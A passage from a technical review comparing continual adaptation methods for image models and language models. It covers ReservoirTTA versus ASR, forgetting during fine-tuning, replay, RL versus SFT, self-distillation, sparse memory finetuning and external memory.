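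**Routing errors.** When a batch is sent to the wrong parameters, the predictions get worse and those parameters then train on the batch. Vray and colleagues tested how much recognition matters by taking the style vectors from the source model's early layers instead of VGG-19's. On CIFAR100-C, the average error over 20 visits was 28.6% with VGG-19 and 30.7% with the source model, compared with 30.5% for EATA with a single set of parameters. In this test, separate storage reduced the error only when the style vectors came from VGG-19.

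The number of clusters mattered much less. Depending on the threshold, ReservoirTTA found from 9 to more than 100 domains in the 15 corruptions, but the error changed little. At the low end, it grouped the three noises together and three of the blurs together. This probably does little harm, because parameters that suit one corruption in a group also suit the others.

All the methods recognise domains with networks or layers that the stored parameters don't affect. This keeps prototypes from going stale, since the same fog produces the same description months later.

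IMSE can miss gradual shifts because it saves parameters only when the gap between the current input and a running average exceeds a threshold. If the average keeps 99% of its old value at each step, it trails a steady drift by about 100 steps. A drift too slow to cross the threshold within 100 steps therefore never triggers a save, however far it goes. For example, the parameters for clear weather could slowly become parameters for thick fog.

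Zhang and colleagues prove that a simplified DPCore assigns every batch correctly in any order, but the proof assumes well-separated groups of batches, which a gradual stream doesn't have. ReservoirTTA's gain also shrinks on CCC, where corruptions fade into one another. With EATA, it lowered the error from 60.3% to 58.8%. Its effect with ROID is unclear. ROID alone had an error of 58.8% late in the stream, and two tables list 58.4% and 59.3% for what appears to be the same configuration of ReservoirTTA. Replacing ReservoirTTA's clustering method with another standard algorithm raised the error to 71.7%.

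DPCore and ReservoirTTA describe each batch as a whole, so they need all its images to come from one domain. Suppose a feature has a standard deviation of 1 in both fog and night images, with a mean of 0 in fog and 4 at night. A batch split equally between the two has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$. By DPCore's measure, this batch is 3.2 away from each domain, while the domains are 4 apart, so DPCore may create a new entry that matches neither. S-Prompts avoids this by choosing a prompt for each image separately.

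Once ReservoirTTA has 16 models, it sends each unfamiliar batch to the model with the nearest style and trains that model on it. It never removes a model to make room for a new one. In a stream of 100 domains, the early ones could claim all 16 models, and later ones would have to share them, at an average of about six domains per model. Domains that share a model would then interfere with each other again. On CIFAR100-C, the error levelled off only when the limit reached 16, which is just enough for the 15 corruptions and the source domain.

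### Two comparisons that disagree

Published tests disagree on whether separate storage works better than resetting part of one model. Lim and colleagues found that their Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR) beat ReservoirTTA by a wide margin on CCC-Hard when they added each method to ROID. Iftee and colleagues found that ReservoirTTA did better on their Cyclic-TTA benchmark, with an error of 52.4% on ImageNet-C compared with 56.4% for ASR. The table gives all results as accuracy.

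| Stream | Tested by | Added to | ReservoirTTA (%) | ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCC-Hard | Lim and colleagues | ROID | 13.7 | 22.2 |
| CCC-Hard | Lim and colleagues | EATA | 7.6 | 16.2 |
| CCC-Medium | Lim and colleagues | EATA | 42.0 | 40.8 |
| CCC-Easy | Lim and colleagues | EATA | 51.5 | 50.4 |
| Four recurring corruptions | Lim and colleagues | ROID | 36.8 | 41.6 |
| Cyclic ImageNet-C | Iftee and colleagues | – | 47.6 | 43.6 |
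| Cyclic CIFAR100-C | Iftee and colleagues | – | 68.6 | 59.5 |

Whether domains return does not reliably predict if storage or resets will win. ASR, a reset method, also won on a stream that repeated the same four corruptions 20 times (fifth row). ReservoirTTA, a storage method, won on the easier levels of CCC when Lim and colleagues added both methods to EATA.

The implementations may differ as much as the streams. In their main text, Iftee and colleagues don't name the methods to which they added ASR and ReservoirTTA. Their figures for ASR are worse than their figures for plain ROID, by 1.8 points on ImageNet-C and 11.1 on CIFAR100-C. But Lim and colleagues found that adding ASR to ROID improved it on all their benchmarks. Either Iftee and colleagues added ASR to a weaker method than ROID, or ASR's settings, which Lim and colleagues tuned on a stream with 1,000 classes, don't suit streams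 with 10 or 100.

ReservoirTTA may be at a similar disadvantage in Lim and colleagues' runs. It was already almost four points behind plain ROID on the first visit to the four recurring corruptions, before any of them had come back, so poor memory can't explain that deficit. In Vray and colleagues' own runs, which used all 15 corruptions and a version of ROID without one of its losses, the two methods started almost level.

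The results on CCC-Hard suggest a real difference between the methods. The source model is almost always wrong there, so error accumulation is probably a bigger problem than forgetting. ReservoirTTA cannot repair a model that has accumulated errors, and it may copy such a model when a new domain appears. The results with ETA, which has no protection against collapse, fit this explanation, with accuracy on CCC-Hard of 1.2% for ReservoirTTA and 17.1% for ASR. The four recurring corruptions may favour ASR for another reason. Three of them are kinds of noise, and separate models would divide the training that a single model can share across those three.

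Running both methods on both streams with the same base method would show how much of the reversal comes from the streams. The two methods could also be combined, with a reset returning a damaged fog model to an earlier saved version instead of the source weights.

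## Language models adapted to one domain after another

For a large language model, a new domain may be a field such as chemistry, a task such as calling software tools, or a set of facts from after its training. Developers usually teach the model a new domain in a separate stage called fine-tuning, then release it with fixed weights. In the most common form, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to predict each token (a word or part of a word) of example answers written by people or other models. Because these answers are mostly correct, wrong pseudo-labels are rarely the problem, but training on the answers can still change weights that the model uses for earlier tasks.

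### Testing before and after each stage

A fine-tuned model doesn't change while it answers test questions, so researchers can test it before and after each training stage. They use held-out questions from the new task and every earlier task, along with general benchmarks for abilities such as programming. They measure forgetting as the drop in scores on the earlier tasks and the general benchmarks.

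Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, used SFT to teach chemistry to the open model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its chemistry score rose from 32.1% to 66.2%, while its average on six general benchmarks fell from 65.5% to 53.4%. Among those benchmarks, the score for following instructions fell from 74.3% to 35.3%, but the score for working out what a pronoun refers to rose from 71.1% to 73.7%.

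Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, found that performance drops mostly on tests where the model has to write out an answer, such as code or mathematics. Multiple-choice scores change much less. Some apparent forgetting may be a lost ability to produce a usable answer, with the knowledge still in the network. Testing the same ability in both formats would help to distinguish this from lost knowledge.

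### Replaying pretraining text

Replay also works for language models, and it can work with only a small amount of old text. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) reports that forgetting fell significantly when pretraining text made up 1% of the fine-tuning data, or about 600,000 tokens in one case. The old text has to be varied, because when that 1% came from too small a pool, the model trained on the same passages many times and overfitted to them.

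Developers who fine-tune someone else's model seldom have its pretraining text, but *Forgetting in Language Models* shows that the model can write a substitute. The method samples text $x$ from a frozen copy of the model, whose next-token probabilities are $p_0$, and penalises the model in training for predicting that text differently:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_0}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid x_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)\right], \qquad \mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

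The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree. If the frozen copy gives two possible next words probabilities of 0.5 each and the fine-tuned model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51.

The researchers tried this on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small chat model, while teaching it Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware. Given only the marker that opens a document, the model wrote text that resembled pretraining data, such as the start of a clinical-trial report and some Python code. Applying the penalty to this text almost eliminated the drop in scores on three science and general-knowledge benchmarks. Applying it to public text from another model's pretraining data worked as well. But ordinary next-token training on that public text made forgetting worse, possibly because the model then had to learn a second new distribution. These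 runs paired every batch of new text with a batch of replayed text, so they don't show whether 1% would have been enough.

Replay cannot add capacity to a network that has none left. A 6-million-parameter model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English, while a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved its Spanish without getting worse at English.

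Replaying old text can also help with the new task. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) found that mixing in general web text was as useful as having 1.87 times as much data for instruction following, 1.49 times as much for mathematics and 1.09 times as much for code. However, replay doesn't make up for introducing a domain only at fine-tuning. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), models pretrained on data that included music predicted music data better after fine-tuning than models pretrained without it, whether the share of replayed text was 0%, 10% or 20%.

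### Learning from the model's own answers

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a checker marks them right or wrong, and training makes the right ones more likely. This is called on-policy learning because the model trains on its own output. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared RL with SFT by teaching Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct mathematics, chemistry and tool use. They trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best combinations of new-task and general benchmark scores that each method reached. RL left the general benchmark scores almost unchanged. SFT reached similar scores on the new tasks only by losing earlier abilities, most sharply when the new task was mathematics.

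They then looked for a quantity that predicts forgetting whatever the training method. The best was the KL divergence between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the fine-tuned model $\pi$, averaged over questions $x$ from the new task $\tau$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \tau}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot \mid x))\big]$$

Measuring the divergence requires no old data. The main test used a small network that recognised clothing and judged whether handwritten digits were odd or even. Any even digit counted as a correct answer for a picture of a 4, so the network could be perfectly accurate in many different ways. A curve based on the divergence explained 96% of the variation in how much the network forgot about clothing, compared with at most 58% for measures of how far the weights had moved. In the language models, the divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting.

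A small example shows why RL tends to stay close to the starting model. Suppose a model gives two correct answers probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, and wrong answers share the remaining 0.5. RL reinforces each correct answer in proportion to how often the model produces it, which moves their probabilities towards 0.8 and 0.2. Training on demonstrations that always use the second answer moves them towards 0 and 1. Both results are perfectly accurate, but $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ is 0.69 for the first and 2.30 for the second. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, RL converges to the accurate solution with the smallest divergence. The proof measures divergence in this reverse direction, which predicted forgetting slightly less well in the digit experiment (93%).

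SFT can also keep a model close to the original if its training examples are close to what the original model would produce. In the digit experiment, SFT on labels chosen to minimise divergence from the original model caused even less forgetting than RL, and SFT on the outputs of an RL-trained model matched RL. RL's advantage therefore seems to come from the answers it trains on.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker link between divergence and forgetting. The correlation was only 0.52, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. The study estimated divergence from 100 examples, so noise may have lowered the correlation. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), RL preserved more of a three-billion-parameter model's original circuits than SFT did, but learned the new task more slowly.

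*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces forgetting to tokens where the model confidently predicts something that contradicts the example answer. Leaving those tokens out of training nearly eliminated forgetting. This is compatible with the divergence account, since reversing a confident prediction greatly changes the model's output.

Forgetting also depends on which model wrote the training examples. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that training on answers from Qwen3-32B caused much broader forgetting in Gemma-3-12B-IT, from another model family, than in the related Qwen3-14B-Base. The trained Qwen model even beat the RL-trained models on one difficult science test.

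### A model that teaches itself from examples

RL needs a checker, but for many tasks developers have only example answers. Self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), the method that Shenfeld and colleagues proposed in 2026, uses such examples for on-policy learning. The same model acts as both student and teacher:

1. The student receives a question and writes an answer.
2. The teacher receives the question together with an expert's answer.
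3. Both compute probabilities for every next token of the student's answer.
4. The student takes a gradient step towards the teacher's probabilities.
5. The teacher's weights move slightly towards the student's.

The last step makes this a mean teacher, as in CoTTA. This teacher is given a correct answer, whereas CoTTA's is given only the unlabelled image. The model solved 100% of the tool-use tasks with the expert's answer in its input and 42% without it. With the answer, its divergence from the starting model was 0.68, compared with 1.26 for a model trained with SFT.

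Choosing how fast the teacher follows the student involves the same compromise as in image models. A frozen teacher was stable but couldn't reflect what the student had learned, and using the current student as its own teacher made training unstable. The researchers tried moving the teacher 1% to 5% of the way toward the student at each step. At 1%, the contribution of the teacher's old weights halves every 69 steps, and at 5% it halves every 14.

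| Accuracy (%) | Starting model | SFT | SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 |
| General benchmarks after chemistry | 65.5 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 |
| General benchmarks after tool use | 65.5 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 |
| General benchmarks after medical questions | 65.5 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

When one model learned all three tasks in turn, SDFT largely preserved its performance on the earlier ones, while with SFT its performance on each task began to drop once training moved to the next.

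SDFT takes about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It also depends on the model's ability to learn from an example in its input. On chemistry, SDFT did worse than SFT with a three-billion-parameter model, but beat it by four points with seven billion parameters and by seven points with 14 billion. *iSDFT* (2026) argues that SDFT favours learning over retention because it treats the teacher's prediction as the complete solution at every token.

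### Gentler fine-tuning as a rival explanation

Shenfeld and colleagues chose each method's settings by its score on the new task alone. Joshi and colleagues argue that this makes SFT appear to cause more forgetting than it has to. They repeated the tool-use experiment with a lower learning rate and smaller batches. SFT then scored 1.03 points lower on tool use, a difference of one question on the 97-question test, but kept 9.27 points more on earlier abilities.

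They also tuned both methods to maximize the sum of the gain on the new task and the change in earlier abilities, which they now measured with nine kinds of test.

| Percentage points | SFT, gain | SFT, loss | SDFT, gain | SDFT, loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 34.6 | 1.4 | 37.0 | 3.2 |
| Tool use | 28.5 | 2.7 | 28.5 | 2.1 |
| US bar exam questions | 23.3 | 9.9 | 26.7 | 5.4 |

SFT was competitive on the first two tasks, but SDFT was clearly better on the bar exam. When Joshi and colleagues allowed a loss of at most three points there, SDFT gained 18.5 points and SFT gained 7.3. SDFT also tolerated a wider range of learning rates, but both methods forgot a lot at the highest ones.

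The same effect appeared in a comparison with RL. When Llama-3.1-8B trained on general-knowledge questions, gentler SFT matched RL's gain with essentially no loss of earlier abilities. On-policy learning is therefore not necessary for retention, at least on these tasks. The result is consistent with the divergence account, because gentler training may also keep a model closer to its starting point. The objection about tuning applies less to *RL's Razor*, which compared the best trade-offs over many settings, but only if those settings included gentle enough training.

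*(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) also finds that low learning rates help preserve the original model's features and abilities. However, low rates slow training. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, halving an already low rate roughly doubled the number of steps without reducing forgetting further, while replay allowed fast training with little forgetting.

Choosing settings that preserve old abilities also requires testing those abilities repeatedly. Joshi and colleagues reduced this testing by using only three of the nine kinds of test (general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests). These three led to the same choice of settings as all nine on each of the three tasks studied.

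### Updating only the memory a fact uses

Another approach limits which weights can change. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced one layer of a model with 1.3 billion parameters by a memory layer, a table of a million slots. Each slot has a key and a value, both vectors. For each token, the layer compares a query $q(x)$ with the keys, selects the set $I$ of the 32 best matches, and averages their values:

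$$y = \sum_{i \in I} s_i v_i, \qquad s = \text{softmax}\big(K_I\, q(x)\big)$$

The layer makes four such selections per token, so it reads only a tiny part of the table. Training every slot that a new fact reads still causes forgetting, because some of them serve general purposes such as grammar. Lin and colleagues therefore score the slots with TF-IDF, a formula from document search that favours words common in one document but rare elsewhere:

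$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{c(i)}{\sum_j c(j)} \cdot \log \frac{|B| + 1}{b(i) + 1}$$

Here $c(i)$ is the number of times the model reads slot $i$ on the current batch, and $b(i)$ is the number of background batches, out of $|B| = 1{,}000$ batches of ordinary pretraining text, on which it reads that slot. Suppose the current batch produces 10,000 reads. A slot that receives 50 of them and is read on nine background batches scores $0.005 \times \log(1001/10) = 0.023$. A slot that receives 200 but is read on every background batch scores $0.02 \times \log(1001/1001) = 0$. The method trains the values of the highest-scoring slots and freezes everything else.

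In the main test, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one at a time, with 500 trainable slots per step. Its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of factual questions, fell by 11%. The score fell by 71% with low-rank adapters and by 89% when all the weights could change, although these methods learned no more of the new facts. The sparse method used a different optimiser from the other two, but it also forgot less when all three used the same one. Lin and colleagues varied the learning rates and other settings of all three methods, and the sparse method still had the best trade-off between learning and forgetting, so a poor choice of learning rate is unlikely to explain the difference.

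The method needs no domain boundaries, unlike storing a separate set of parameters for each labelled domain. But the background counts stay fixed during fine-tuning, so they protect pretraining knowledge but not newly learned facts, and a later fact could overwrite a slot that an earlier one used. This did little harm over the 1,000 trivia facts tested, as recall kept improving throughout. Two follow-ups, *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) and *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (2026), compare TF-IDF with a score based on KL divergence.

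### Unlabelled streams of text

*CTTA-T* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) is the closest counterpart to the image experiments. It adapts a small language model, trained to find answers in English passages, to a stream of unlabelled questions. The long version of the stream has 11 domains, including questions with typing or speech-recognition errors, questions in Arabic, Chinese and Spanish, and passages from web searches.

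CTTA-T trains a student on a teacher's predictions. When the teacher is unsure, it predicts several times with different parts of the network switched off, and the method discards inputs on which these predictions are too inconsistent. The factor $m$ in the teacher's moving average, which is usually fixed, depends here on how much the new text has changed the main directions of variation $V$ in the text features:

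$$m_t = 1 - \|V_{t+1} - V_t\|_F^2$$

A lower limit keeps $m_t$ from falling too far. The method also resets randomly chosen teacher weights to their source values. A large shift speeds up its teacher, whereas PeTTA slows its teacher when features drift.

The table shows how many answers exactly matched the correct one. SAR, a competing method, ignores inputs the model is uncertain about and looks for weights where small changes do little harm.

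| Exact matches (%) | Mean of six orders | Long stream, first order | Long stream, third order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model, frozen | 54.2 | 55.9 | 55.9 |
| Tent | 26.8 | 36.0 | 8.3 |
| CoTTA | 39.1 | 47.7 | 16.0 |
| SAR | 52.1 | 53.1 | 50.4 |
| CTTA-T | 55.9 | 57.7 | 57.7 |
| CTTA-T without restoration | 47.6 | 48.7 | 39.5 |

CTTA-T is the only adapting method here that beats the frozen model on average, and only by 1.6 points. Restoration accounts for 8.2 points of its score, while varying the teacher's speed adds 0.5 over a fixed factor of 0.99. As with CoTTA on images, much of the stability comes from the source weights. These are online scores, so although they show that Tent collapses, they don't show whether CTTA-T still handles typing errors after a long run of Arabic.

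Liu and colleagues also tested much larger models without adaptation. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched 57.3% of the answers exactly, close to the 57.6% that CTTA-T averaged over two source models. A broadly trained model may need less adaptation, as Schneider and colleagues found with images.

### Notes and documents outside the network

Deployed assistants mostly avoid these problems by not training during use. Shenfeld and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that current AI systems can adapt through retrieval or prompting but do not update their parameters after deployment. Niu and colleagues, in a survey later that year, also describe freezing models at release as the traditional practice, and list external memory among the parts that a deployed system can update instead. Individual products may differ from these general descriptions.

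An external memory is a store of notes, past conversations or documents. When a question arrives, the system searches the store and adds what it finds to the model's input. Saving a new note doesn't change the model's weights or the other notes, so it cannot overwrite anything. People can also read, correct or delete a note, which is hard to do with a fact spread over a network's weights.

The system still has to find the right entry. Shenfeld and colleagues tested a model on natural disasters from 2025, about which it could initially answer nothing. When given the right article every time, as a perfect search would do, the model got all the details right in 91% of its answers. Without an article to consult, it reached 89% after SDFT, 80% after SFT on questions and answers, and 9% after further training on the articles. If the model can answer only when the search succeeds, a search that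 finds the right article 80% of the time would lower the score from 91% to 73%. The search would have to succeed about 98% of the time to match SDFT.

External memory can also contain wrong or outdated entries. If a user moves from Paris to Berlin, the assistant may store the new address without deleting the old one, and a later search may return either. A wrong note can mislead the model every time the search returns it, much as a wrong pseudo-label in a replay buffer can enter training repeatedly. The note doesn't change the model's weights, though, so deleting it removes the error from later answers unless the assistant has copied the error into other notes.
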